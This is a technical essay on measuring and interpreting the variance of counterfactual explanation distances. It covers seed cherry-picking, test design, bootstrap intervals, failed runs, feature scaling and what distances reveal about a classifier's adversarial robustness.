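Spread also lets whoever runs the explainer run it several times and pass on the answer they like best. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a lender who tells a refused applicant that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He had also found that she would have been accepted if she were a man, but he kept this from her, even though he had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features.

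Their definition of cherry-picking considers a set of models and explanation methods, where each combination produces one counterfactual for a given input. A utility function ranks these counterfactuals, for example by their distance from the input, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first. Each random seed counts as a separate method, or as a separate model if it affects training, so ten seeds for one explainer give ten candidates.

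This definition doesn't depend on intent. Suppose a bank lists ten seeds, picks one at random for each applicant and ranks counterfactuals by distance. Its explanation counts as cherry-picked whenever another of the ten seeds gives a shorter distance. If all ten distances are equal, whether it counts as cherry-picked depends on the tie-breaking rule, although the counterfactuals may still change different features.

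Hinns and colleagues first tested whether an auditor could catch a provider who secretly avoids counterfactuals that change sex, relationship or marital status. They used Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, with one random forest and ten seeds for DiCE. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the auditor could rerun the seeds on ten inputs and see that some of the choices weren't the closest. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features, the auditor found nothing on the same ten inputs. The auditor would have had to check more inputs, because the provider's choice was worse than the best available on only 8 of the first 100.

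They then compared the effect of such a restriction with the effect of chance. The version of DiCE they used replaces randomly chosen features with values from training records. It starts with one feature, increases the number until the decision changes, and returns the first valid counterfactual. They ran it with 50 seeds for training the model and 50 for the counterfactual search, once with every feature free to change and once with the sensitive features locked, for a total of 200 runs. For each run, they averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 test inputs.

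Locking features only removes options, so a search that always found the best counterfactual could never do better with features locked. Yet in 25 of the 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds, the restricted run changed fewer features on average. The unrestricted search must have missed better counterfactuals in those pairs. Hinns and colleagues attribute this to DiCE stopping at the first valid result, since locking features can keep it from making unhelpful changes.

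For this explainer, the averages depended more on the counterfactual seed, which controls the randomness of the search, than on the model seed, which controls the randomness of training. Distance and plausibility (how realistic the counterfactual is) were also sensitive to the seeds.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that variation between seeds can hide deliberate selection, because it often exceeds the effect of the selection on the usual quality scores. Reproducing the reported run can't rule out selection either, because it shows only that the stated seed gives the stated result, not how many other seeds the provider tried first. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend rules on the choice of seeds.

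The experiment used one dataset, one type of classifier and mainly one explainer, so the 25% may not hold in other settings. The restricted run did no better in the other 75 pairs, so an auditor who could make many runs might still detect the restriction. Individual applicants probably face more variation than these averages suggest, because averaging over 500 inputs makes the effect of chance about 22 times smaller ($\sqrt{500}\approx 22$) if chance affects each input independently.

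### When different answers are useful

Applicants may want more than one counterfactual. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) point out in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* that someone whose only counterfactual is to change sex or have less education can't do much with it, and that further options make a usable one more likely. But they distinguish between settings where everyone has the same goal, such as a doctor and a patient, and settings where interests conflict, such as a bank and a refused applicant. A bank that can choose among several explanations will probably choose the one that suits it, and it can get several by running a random explainer repeatedly.

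What the variance means depends on whether the applicant sees all the options. In an invented example, an applicant has three counterfactuals, at distances of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4. One explainer returns all three in every run, and the applicant picks whichever is easiest. Another returns one of the three at random, so the applicant never sees the others. The variance of the three distances is 0.287 in both cases, although it reflects intended diversity in the first and noise in the second.

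To separate the two, one should compare whole runs instead of pooling all the distances. For an explainer that returns a set, a suitable measure is the distance to the nearest counterfactual in each run's set. This distance is always 1.1 for the first explainer, so its variance is zero. The second explainer returns only one counterfactual per run, so the variance is still 0.287. If an explainer returned three options every time but the nearest was at 1.1 in one run and 1.9 in the next, the applicant would have a choice, but the quality of the options would still depend on the seed.

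## Running the test and estimating the variance

The steps of a test of within-input variance should come in this order, because most of the choices that can spoil the result come before the first run:

1. Freeze the classifier and the preprocessing.
2. Choose the distance measure and the feature scaling.
3. Sample the inputs and fix a target class for each.
4. Fix the explainer's settings and write down the seeds.
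5. Run the explainer equally often on every input and keep every output, including the failures.
6. Check the validity of each counterfactual with the frozen classifier.
7. Compute the within-input and between-input variance.
8. Attach an interval to each.

### Before the first run

The thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) gives further evidence that the classifier has to stay fixed. For each of four online courses, it trained five classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and used counterfactuals to score the importance of each feature for 100 students. The scores varied a lot between classifiers. With one classifier and only the explainer's seed changed, they varied much less, and on two courses hardly at all. These were importance scores, but distances would probably behave similarly.

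Preprocessing is part of the classifier. In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) compared their new search method with nine other heuristics on neural networks. They scaled each numerical feature to between 0 and 1 using its lowest and highest training values, and on two of the datasets they replaced missing values with training medians. Recalculating the lowest and highest values on new data would change the distances even if the explainer returned the same counterfactuals.

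Two explainers may also need different software, which makes it hard to give them the same classifier. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, reproduced five explainers for images, some written for PyTorch and others for Keras. They had to build each network in both frameworks, and the two versions differed in accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points. One network converted from a shared file made one explainer fail on almost every image. In such a comparison, a difference in spread between explainers could come from the networks.

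The sample of inputs should resemble the people who will receive explanations. For each network, Pal and colleagues used 50 inputs that were not in its training data and that it had classified correctly. This is reasonable for comparing search methods, but a bank that did the same would leave out applicants it had wrongly refused, who have a particular interest in an explanation.

With more than two classes, the target class also needs to stay the same in every run. Otherwise, an explainer's distances will vary partly because its counterfactuals cross different class boundaries. Kareem and colleagues tried every target class on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One explainer, PIECE, turned a 5 into a 6 in 55% of cases but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%.

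The explainer's settings directly affect the spread of the distances. Conti and colleagues keep the settings fixed because a method that draws enough samples gives almost the same answer every time. A time limit is also a setting, and its effect depends on the computer, so the test record should include the hardware.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends seeding every source of randomness and recording the seeds with the output, but notes that exact repetition is often impractical on graphics processors. It is therefore worth running one seed twice to see how much the results vary when the seed is fixed. Writing the seeds down beforehand also makes it harder to drop an inconvenient run later. Each combination of input and run should have its own seed, since reusing the same five seeds on every input could make errors on different inputs correlated.

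### How many runs

With only a few runs, the standard deviation is itself very uncertain. If the distances on one input follow a normal distribution, there is an exact interval for their true standard deviation. Virtual Laboratories' *Interval Estimation* derives the interval for the variance, and HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008) points out that taking square roots gives the one for the standard deviation:

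$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\;\;\text{to}\;\;s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs and $s$ is the estimated standard deviation, calculated with $n-1$ in the denominator. The two $\chi^2$ values are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The table gives the ends of the 95% interval as multiples of $s$.

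| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 31.9 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.29 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.16 |

With 5 runs, the true standard deviation could be nearly three times the estimate, and even with 30 it could be about a third higher.

Published work often uses only a few repetitions. *CONFEX* repeats each experiment twice and reports an average distance of "2.58 ± 0.00" for its own method on one credit dataset, but two repetitions can easily agree by chance. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026), which explains classifiers of graphs, used three seeds and warns that the resulting standard deviation gives only an order of magnitude.

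A small sample can also give a false sense of precision. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for training agents by trial and error, compared 3 seeds with 20 on eight tasks. On two of them, the 95% interval for the average score was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and the next 17 varied more. This could not be detected from the three-seed results.

In the earlier example, each of the three loan applicants had four runs. If we divide by three when estimating the variance, applicant A's distances have a standard deviation of 0.13, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.48. Applicant C's have a standard deviation of 0.26, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.96. Four runs are far too few to establish that C's distances are twice as variable as A's, as they appeared to be.

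To assess the explainer in general rather than for one applicant, runs on different inputs can be pooled. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) did this for language models trained in 16 configurations, with five runs of one configuration and two of each of the others. The five runs provide four degrees of freedom and each pair provides one, for a total of 19, as many as 20 runs of a single configuration would give. The pooled estimate of the noise was 0.0036. An earlier estimate, inferred from a single run of each configuration, was 0.0102, almost three times as large.

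For an explainer, two runs on each of 50 inputs give 50 degrees of freedom and an interval from 0.84 to 1.24 times the estimate. Five runs on each give 200 degrees of freedom and an interval from 0.91 to 1.11. Pooling assumes that the variance is the same on every input. If it isn't, the result is still an average over inputs, but it doesn't apply to any particular applicant, and its interval is too narrow. A claim about one applicant needs at least 30 runs on that applicant.

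Five runs may also be too few for finer questions. Conti and colleagues, who normally ran each explainer 50 times, checked how their results changed with fewer runs. The results for the real explainers changed little, except that on one dataset, five runs made the features look easier to tell apart than they were.

To compare two explainers, the engineering guide suggests running a pilot of perhaps 10 seeds to estimate $s$, now the standard deviation of the difference between the two, and then deciding the smallest difference $\Delta$ that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is $7.8\,(s/\Delta)^2$ pairs of runs. If $s$ is 0.2 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, this comes to about 31 pairs.

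The accuracy of the between-input variance estimate depends mainly on the number of inputs, while extra runs per input only reduce a small bias. Each input's mean distance contains noise from its runs, so the variance of the means overestimates the between-input variance by the within-input variance divided by the number of runs. For the three applicants, subtracting this bias of $0.039/4\approx 0.010$ reduces the estimate from 1.156 to 1.146.

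*The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar pattern in a quality score for image generators. The score varied by about 1.3% between generators trained with different seeds, and by about 0.4% between samples from the same generator. With ten samples per generator, sampling noise contributed less than 5% of the variance in the generators' average scores, so further precision required training more generators.

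### Intervals for skewed distances

The normal approximation is often poor for counterfactual distances because they tend to be skewed toward large values. In the earlier example, seven of eight runs gave distances between 1.0 and 1.3, and the eighth got stuck at 5.0. If one run in eight gets stuck on average, the true standard deviation is 1.27. But about half of all tests with 5 runs would contain no stuck run. Such a test would typically give a standard deviation of about 0.10, and the upper end of its interval would be near 0.30, less than a quarter of the true value.

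A bootstrap avoids assuming a normal distribution. It treats the test results as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them. When each input has been run several times, the sampling has two stages. The first stage draws inputs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test, so some inputs appear more than once and others not at all. The second stage samples from each drawn input's runs in the same way. The variance is then computed from the resulting sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the computed variances form the interval.

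Resampling starts with the inputs because runs on the same input share a boundary distance and local minima. Pooling all the runs and resampling them individually would treat these related runs as independent evidence.

Treating correlated runs as independent can greatly understate the standard error. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that an AI agent stores for itself, ran five models on each of nine seeds. Runs with the same seed had a correlation of 0.69. The standard formula for the loss of information is $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. This gives about 3.75, so the 45 runs carried only as much information as 12 independent ones. The standard error of a pooled average was 0.105, but treating the runs as independent gave 0.056.

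In the loan example, the correlation between two runs on the same applicant is about 0.97, so the twelve runs give roughly as much information about the average distance as three independent runs would.

Pal and colleagues applied the same principle to whole networks. Their bootstrap resampled 60 trained networks because inputs tested on the same network share its decision boundary. This suits a claim about networks in general, but for a test of one frozen classifier, resampling starts with the inputs.

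The bootstrap can't reproduce a kind of failure that didn't occur in the test, so 5 runs on one input that all avoid the bad local minimum still give a misleadingly narrow interval. With 5 runs on each of 50 inputs and the same one-in-eight rate, about 31 of the 250 runs would get stuck, and the interval would reflect them. The bootstrap also needs enough inputs, and resampling only three loan applicants would be close to useless. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, standard errors that accounted for the groups differed from those that didn't by a factor of up to 2.6 with three seeds, but the two agreed to within 2% with nine.

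A smaller problem is that drawing runs with replacement repeats some of them. With $n$ runs per input, this multiplies the resampled within-input variance by $(n-1)/n$ on average. With 5 runs, the variance is 20% too low, and multiplying each resampled variance by 1.25 corrects it.

### Failed runs

A run fails if it finishes without a valid counterfactual that respects the constraints. Kareem and colleagues attribute failures to time limits, overly restrictive search settings, and bugs in the original code. In the comparison by Pal and colleagues, two methods built for attacking classifiers mostly returned points that reached the target class but broke a constraint, for example by changing a feature that had to stay fixed.

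Dropping failed runs biases the variance, usually downward, because searches tend to fail when the counterfactual is hard to find. Suppose that, with unlimited time, six runs on one applicant would give distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 3.0 and 4.0. Their standard deviation is 1.20. If a time limit makes the last two runs fail, the standard deviation of the remaining four is 0.26. The explainer then looks almost five times as consistent only because its searches were stopped earlier.

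Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025), in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, give a real example of failures making a score look better, though they measured validity after retraining rather than distance. They tested three explainers that use generative networks. The simplest task was to turn a handwritten 1 into an 8. They then retrained the classifier ten times with different seeds and measured the invalidation rate, the share of counterfactuals that became invalid. The last column of the table divides this rate by the initial validity.

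| Explainer | Initial validity | Invalidation rate | Share of valid counterfactuals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 1.00 | 0.195 | 19.5% |
| CounteRGAN | 0.15 | 0.015 | 10% |
| C3LT | 0.65 | 0.005 | 0.8% |

For someone who needs a working explanation, REVISE was a much better choice than CounteRGAN, since 80.5% of its counterfactuals were valid after retraining, against 13.5% for CounteRGAN. CounteRGAN's invalidation rate was 13 times lower, largely because 85% of its counterfactuals were invalid from the start and so couldn't be invalidated by retraining. Among the valid ones, its loss rate was about half that of REVISE. C3LT lost very few counterfactuals, but only 64.5% were valid after retraining because so many had been invalid from the start.

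Kareem and colleagues report distances for successful counterfactuals only. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 27% to 69% on MNIST and from 66% to 99% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, PIECE had the smallest average L2 distance, 15.31, with a standard deviation of 4.66. C-Min-Edit, another method, averaged 16.12 with a standard deviation of 5.77. But PIECE succeeded in only 75% of attempts, compared with 99% for C-Min-Edit. If PIECE's failed attempts would have had an average distance above about 18.6, its overall average would no longer be the smallest. That threshold is less than one standard deviation above PIECE's reported average, so the ranking could easily be due to leaving out the failures.

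Keeping invalid counterfactuals in the average causes the opposite problem. On the same credit dataset, *CONFEX* reports an average distance of 1.69 for an exact solver, which always finds the nearest valid counterfactual. The Wachter search appears to do better, with an average of 0.40. The paper's explanation is that only 84% of the counterfactuals from the search were valid. That probably explains only part of the gap, because even if all the invalid points had a distance of zero, the valid ones would average only 0.48. The solver also had to return proper values for categorical features, such as one type of employment rather than a fraction of two, and the paper notes that some competing methods did not. A fair test applies the same validity and constraint checks to every method.

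There are three main ways to treat failures, and they give very different results for the six runs with the time limit:

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Report separately | Standard deviation 0.26, with 4 of 6 runs successful |
| Rank last | Median 1.5, upper quartile beyond any returned distance |
| Assign a capped distance of 2.0 | Standard deviation 0.41 |
| Assign a capped distance of 5.0 | Standard deviation 1.92 |

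A test should at least report failures separately. This lets readers see how serious the bias could be, but doesn't remove it. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) proposes standard measures that include a separate figure for coverage, the share of test cases that receive a good counterfactual.

Ranking failures last treats each one as an infinite distance. This makes the variance impossible to compute, but the median and other quantiles can still be used if they fall among the successes. Pal and colleagues take this approach by reporting a success rate for each method, which is the share of all 9,000 attempts that returned a valid counterfactual within 5% of the shortest distance found by any of the heuristic methods. One rival method returned a valid counterfactual in 93.6% of attempts but met the 5% standard in only 41.1%, a gap that the validity rate alone would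 not show. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) similarly reports the share of successes within a maximum distance.

A capped distance makes it possible to compute a variance, but the result depends heavily on the cap. The variance can also be misleadingly low when failures are common. An explainer that failed in every run would have a variance of zero, because each run would get the same capped distance. A test that uses a cap should set it in advance, for example at the largest distance the search can cover, and show the result for at least one other cap.

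The medical imaging paper compares explainers only on images where every method succeeded, which probably favours easy images. Pal and colleagues had this problem with exact solvers, which finished on only "a small and easy subset" of inputs for their deeper networks, so they left the solvers' median distances out of one comparison.

It is better to prevent failures where possible. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, chose each method's settings to minimise L2 distance while keeping a success rate of at least 99%. With so few failures, how they are handled matters much less. Some failures are unavoidable, though. In the *DASH* comparison, a solver proved that no permitted change would alter the decision for 12 of the 9,000 attempts.

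### Feature scaling

The variance of the distances also depends on the units of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, which is easy to correct, but rescaling a single feature can change the result in less obvious ways.

In an invented example, three runs produce counterfactuals that change an applicant's income and savings by (3, 4), (5, 0) and (4, 3), in thousands of pounds. The L2 distance is 5 in every run, so the variance is zero. Suppose the test instead halves the change in savings before computing the distance, because savings differ more between applicants. The distances become 3.61, 5.00 and 4.27, with a variance of 0.49. The same three counterfactuals can therefore look consistent or variable, depending on how the test scales the features.

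Scaling by the lowest and highest training values, as Pal and colleagues do, is sensitive to outliers. If one person in the training data earns £10 million, a raise of £10,000 becomes a distance of about 0.001, and variation in income nearly disappears from the total. Software usually represents a category as a row of zeros with a single one, so switching categories changes two values by 1 and gives an L2 distance of 1.41, while a numerical feature scaled from 0 to 1 can contribute at most 1. If an explainer switches a category in some runs but not in others, those switches alone can dominate the variance.

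Such differences make it hard to compare datasets. In the benchmark by Williams and colleagues, Growing Spheres had an average L2 distance of 1.057 on the Adult census data and 0.006 on a credit dataset. When Williams and colleagues replaced the distance measure used in its search, the average L2 distance on the census data rose to 1.553. Both the measure used in the search and the one used to report the test results therefore need to stay fixed.

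*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* proposes dividing the average distance by the average distance between pairs of existing records that are counterfactuals of each other. Like the divisors suggested earlier, this one doesn't depend on the explainer. But it doesn't cancel a change to the scale of a single feature, so the result in the income and savings example would still depend on which scaling the test used.

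### The number of features

In data with many features, even a poor search can produce distances that hardly vary. Suppose that a search changes each of $d$ features by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation $s$. This is an isotropic search, one that favours no direction. The squared length of a step has a mean of $s^2d$ and a standard deviation of $s^2\sqrt{2d}$. Taking the square root gives a typical length of about $s\sqrt{d}$ with a standard deviation of about $s/\sqrt{2}$. The relative spread is therefore

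$$\frac{s/\sqrt{2}}{s\sqrt{d}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

The variation in step length, relative to the average length, is 0.22 for 10 features and 0.022 for 1,000. It falls because more features make the steps longer, while the absolute variation in their length stays about the same. The formula doesn't include the classifier or the quality of the search.

An example with a boundary shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that the boundary is flat and 1.0 away from the input, and that the search takes random steps with $s=0.5$ until one crosses it. About one step in 44 does so, regardless of the number of features. The distances of the steps that cross are then approximately:

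| Features | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.30 | 16% |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.35 | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 0.35 | 2.2% |

With 1,000 features, the counterfactual is almost 16 times as far away as it needs to be, yet the relative spread is only 2.2%. With 10 features, the relative spread is below the 22% the formula gives because only steps that cross the boundary are counted.

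Growing Spheres has a similar weakness, because almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional shell lies near its outer edge. The version that Pal and colleagues tested draws 1,000 points evenly from each shell's volume. In a shell from 1.0 to 1.2, the nearest of these points typically lies at about 1.00 when there are 10 features, but at about 1.19 when there are 1,000. With 1,000 features, two runs that find a counterfactual in the same shell will therefore give almost the same distance, until the method's final step undoes unnecessary changes.

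Equally crude searches can therefore produce a relative spread of 2% on images and 16% on loan applications. A plain random search on the same inputs, with the same scaling and checks, gives a fair reference point for both the explainer's spread and its mean distance.

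## What the spread says about the classifier's adversarial robustness

Counterfactual distances seem to describe the classifier as well as the explainer, because a classifier is harder to fool with a small change if its inputs lie far from the decision boundary. Its robustness depends on how boundary distances are distributed over the inputs. Within-input variance can't measure this, because the boundary distance cancels out. The variance of boundary distances across inputs isn't enough either, because it can be low both for a classifier that resists attacks and for one that a tiny change would fool on almost every input.

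### Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes a refused loan applicant who gets the bank's software to approve her by claiming to own two more pets than she does. In his other example, an attacker adds dots around a handwritten 0 on a parcel so that the post office's software reads it as a 5, then collects compensation because the parcel was misdirected.

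Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". The search for an adversarial example can be the same optimisation problem as their search for a counterfactual, which trades off the distance from the input against the gap between the classifier's output and the desired one.

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out when counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks return the same point. They compared the Wachter search with two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. For a linear score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ and squared L2 distance, all three move the input along the weight vector $w$ and differ only in step length.

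| Method | Step from the input |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | $-\dfrac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$ |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | $c\,w$, as far as the boundary |
| Wachter search | $\dfrac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$ |

Here $s$ is the target score, and $c$ is the weight the attack puts on changing the decision. In this version of the Wachter search, $\lambda$ multiplies the distance instead of the score, so a smaller $\lambda$ brings the result closer to the target.

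In the first loan example, with weights $(3,4)$, DeepFool's step is the shortest change found earlier, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The Carlini–Wagner attack takes the same step for any $c$ of at least 0.2. With a target score of 0 and $\lambda=1$, the Wachter search takes a step of $(0.577, 0.769)$ and stops 0.038 short of the boundary. Its step matches the other two only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

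Pawelczyk and colleagues instead give an exact match at $\lambda=\|w\|^2/(\|w\|^2-1)$. This value comes from a proof that drops a factor of $1/\lambda$. In the loan example, $\lambda$ would be about 1.04, and the resulting counterfactual would score −0.2, which is still a refusal.

They also derive upper bounds on the distance between the solutions. For the Wachter search and DeepFool, the bound is

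$$\|x_{\text{W}}-x_{\text{DF}}\|_p\le\left\|\Big(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\Big)\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda}+I\,\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\right\|_p\|w\|_p$$

The bound for the Carlini–Wagner attack has the same form, with $-c$ in place of $f(x)/\|w\|_2^2$. On three datasets about income, credit and reoffending, no pair of solutions violated the bounds. This is weak evidence that the solutions are similar, because the bounds can be very loose. In the loan example with $\lambda=1$ and L2 distance, the bound is 24, while the actual gap is 0.038. The bound is so loose because the matrix norm includes directions perpendicular to $w$, and neither method moves in those directions.

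For a target score of 0, the gap is exactly the boundary distance times $\lambda/(\lambda+\|w\|^2)$. The methods therefore agree more closely on inputs near the boundary, as Pawelczyk and colleagues also observed on synthetic data.

Their rank correlations are better evidence. For each input, they ranked the features by how each of two methods changed them and measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical. For neural networks on the Adult and COMPAS data, the average correlation between the Wachter search and the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97. For C-CHVAE, an explainer that searches in a generative model's compressed representation, the correlation with the same attacks was 0.63 to 0.70. But its correlation with an attack that also searches in a compressed representation was 0.98 to 1.00.

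This last agreement is unsurprising, since the two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and every feature is free to change. If they find their solutions within radii $r_1$ and $r_2$, respectively, in the compressed representation, the decoded points are at most $L(r_1+r_2)$ apart, where $L$ is an upper bound on the factor by which the decoder stretches distances.

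Counterfactual distances can estimate how much an attacker needs to change an input if the explainer only minimises distance, as an attack does. An explainer that also requires realistic records usually has to change the input more, so its distances overstate how hard the classifier is to fool.

### When a short distance is a fault

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different, even though the same search can produce both. He rejects the common definition that separates them by purpose, with counterfactuals explaining a decision and adversarial examples deceiving a system. Someone might want a counterfactual to learn how to trick a bank, and an attacker might want a realistic example because it attracts less attention.

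His main distinction between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. A classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks much like a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples.

The second distinction, which he considers less important, is that a counterfactual has to be as close to the input as possible. If an explanation changes an applicant's gender as well as her income, when changing her income would have been enough, she would wrongly conclude that her gender mattered. An attacker doesn't need the smallest change, and examples further beyond the boundary often work better against other classifiers.

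The distance to the decision boundary measures vulnerability only if the correct decision stays the same along the way. An applicant who almost qualifies should be close to approval, but the same short distance is a weakness if she could get approved by claiming two pets she doesn't have.

Images usually meet this condition better than loan applications do. Freiesleben explains that training images of different classes lie far apart, and most of the space between them contains no training data. The nearest point that the classifier labels differently is therefore likely to be misclassified. In tables with a few meaningful features, that point is more often labeled correctly.

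### A robustness score from counterfactual distances

Sharma and colleagues, whose genetic explainer CERTIFAI appeared earlier, turn counterfactual distances into a score for the classifier. The CERScore is the average distance from an input $x$ to the best counterfactual $c^*$ that the search finds for it:

$$\text{CERScore}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[d(x,c^*)\big]$$

A higher score is meant to indicate a more robust classifier. The score can be calculated from the classifier's decisions alone, without access to the model's internals. A normalised version, used to compare results across datasets, divides the score by the average distance between two inputs of the same class. On a diabetes dataset, this version was 0.074 for a decision tree, 0.387 for a support vector machine and 0.486 for a neural network.

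In 2019 they applied the score to three image classifiers, using 50 images from each of 100 classes. They measured distance as 1 divided by SSIM, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to match human judgement. An unchanged image therefore has a distance of 1, not 0. They compared the results with CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from the classifier's gradients.

| Network | CERScore | 95% interval | CLEVER |
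|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 |

The two scores rank the networks in the same order. With only three networks, though, two unrelated scores would do so one time in six.

The CERScore's main problem is that it adds the average excess distance to the average boundary distance, so the classifier appears more robust than it is whenever the search misses a nearer counterfactual. The linear COMPAS classifier discussed earlier would look three times as robust with a score based on Growing Spheres as with one based on the Wachter search.

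The excess can also put classifiers in the wrong order. In a hypothetical example, the average boundary distance is 0.5 for classifier P and 0.4 for classifier Q. If Q's boundary is harder to search, the average excess might be 0.1 for P and 0.4 for Q. P would then score 0.6 and Q 0.8, although Q is less robust.

The image test may also overstate the classifier's robustness, because Sharma and colleagues searched for counterfactuals only in the second most likely class, and another class may be closer.

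The confidence intervals account only for the choice of images, so they don't reflect any of this. Using more images would narrow the intervals but not change the excess.

If Inception-v3's interval is the usual one for 5,000 independent images, the standard deviation of its distances must be about 2.9. The distances average 1.17 and can't be below 1, so for the spread to be that large, a few images must have very large distances. Six images with an SSIM of 0.01 would account for all of the network's lead over ResNet-50. The network may classify such images very robustly, or the search may have done badly on them.

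### What the mean and variance say together

The mean boundary distance doesn't show how many inputs are easy to attack, but the mean and standard deviation together give an upper bound on their share. Let $b$ be the boundary distance of a randomly chosen input, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ over all inputs. An input counts as easy to attack if its boundary distance is at most $e$, where $e$ is less than $m$.

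Take any number $u\ge 0$. An input with $b\le e$ has $m-b+u\ge m-e+u$, so its value of $(m-b+u)^2$ is at least $(m-e+u)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, $(m-b+u)^2$ equals $s^2+u^2$. The share of inputs with $b\le e$, multiplied by the least that each contributes, can't exceed this average, so

$$P(b\le e)\le\frac{s^2+u^2}{(m-e+u)^2}$$

This holds for every $u$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $u=s^2/(m-e)$. Substituting that value gives the result, known as Cantelli's inequality:

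$$P(b\le e)\le\frac{s^2}{s^2+(m-e)^2}$$

If $e$ is greater than $m$, the same argument in the other direction limits the share of inputs at a distance of $e$ or more. The table applies both versions to invented classifiers and an attacker who can change an input by up to 0.4.

| Mean boundary distance | Standard deviation | Share of inputs within 0.4 of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | at most 2.7% |
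| 1.0 | 0.2 | at most 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | at most 41% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | at most 8.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | at least 96% |

For a fixed mean of 1.0, a smaller spread gives a better guarantee. But the classifier in the last row has by far the smallest spread, and an attacker could change its decision on nearly every input. The classifier with a mean of 2.0 has a standard deviation 25 times as large but is much safer. Low variance therefore indicates robustness only if the mean is well above the size of change an attacker can make.

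The bound is cautious because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The 10% in the second row can occur. If 10% of a classifier's inputs have a distance of 0.4 and the rest have a distance of 1.067, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2. If the distances followed a normal distribution, the share would be 0.13%.

#### Measured distances that are too long

The bound applies to true boundary distances, but counterfactual distances are often longer. Suppose the true distances are those in the last row of the table, but the explainer overshoots by 0.7 on every input. The measured mean is then 1.0 and the measured standard deviation is still 0.02. With these numbers, the formula implies that at most 0.11% of inputs lie within 0.4 of the boundary, when the real share is at least 96%. Neither between-input nor within-input variance reveals a constant overshoot.

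Counterfactual distances can prove that a classifier is fragile but not that it is robust. A valid counterfactual at a distance of 0.35 proves that the boundary is no more than 0.35 away, however poor the search was. If the measured distances had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.02, at least 96% of the tested inputs would be within 0.4 of the boundary.

Anyone who has the individual distances can count how many are at most $e$, and at least that many of the tested inputs are vulnerable. The inequality is mainly useful when a paper reports only a mean and a standard deviation.

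### Measured distributions of boundary distance

Showing that a classifier is robust on a given input requires a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input it classifies differently. A neural network verifier tries to establish such a bound by proving that no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less alters the network's decision. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers therefore either compute approximate bounds or take much longer. A counterfactual gives an upper bound on the same distance, so the true distance lies between the two bounds.

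Papers on verification usually fix one $\varepsilon$ and report the share of inputs that pass. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, object that two networks can have the same share even when most passing inputs tolerate only slightly more than $\varepsilon$ on one and far more on the other. They estimate the largest safe change for each input by running the verifier at several values of $\varepsilon$ at once and using the results to narrow the range. Each estimate is a proven lower limit on that input's boundary distance, so the mean and standard deviation of the estimates can go into the inequality without overstating robustness.

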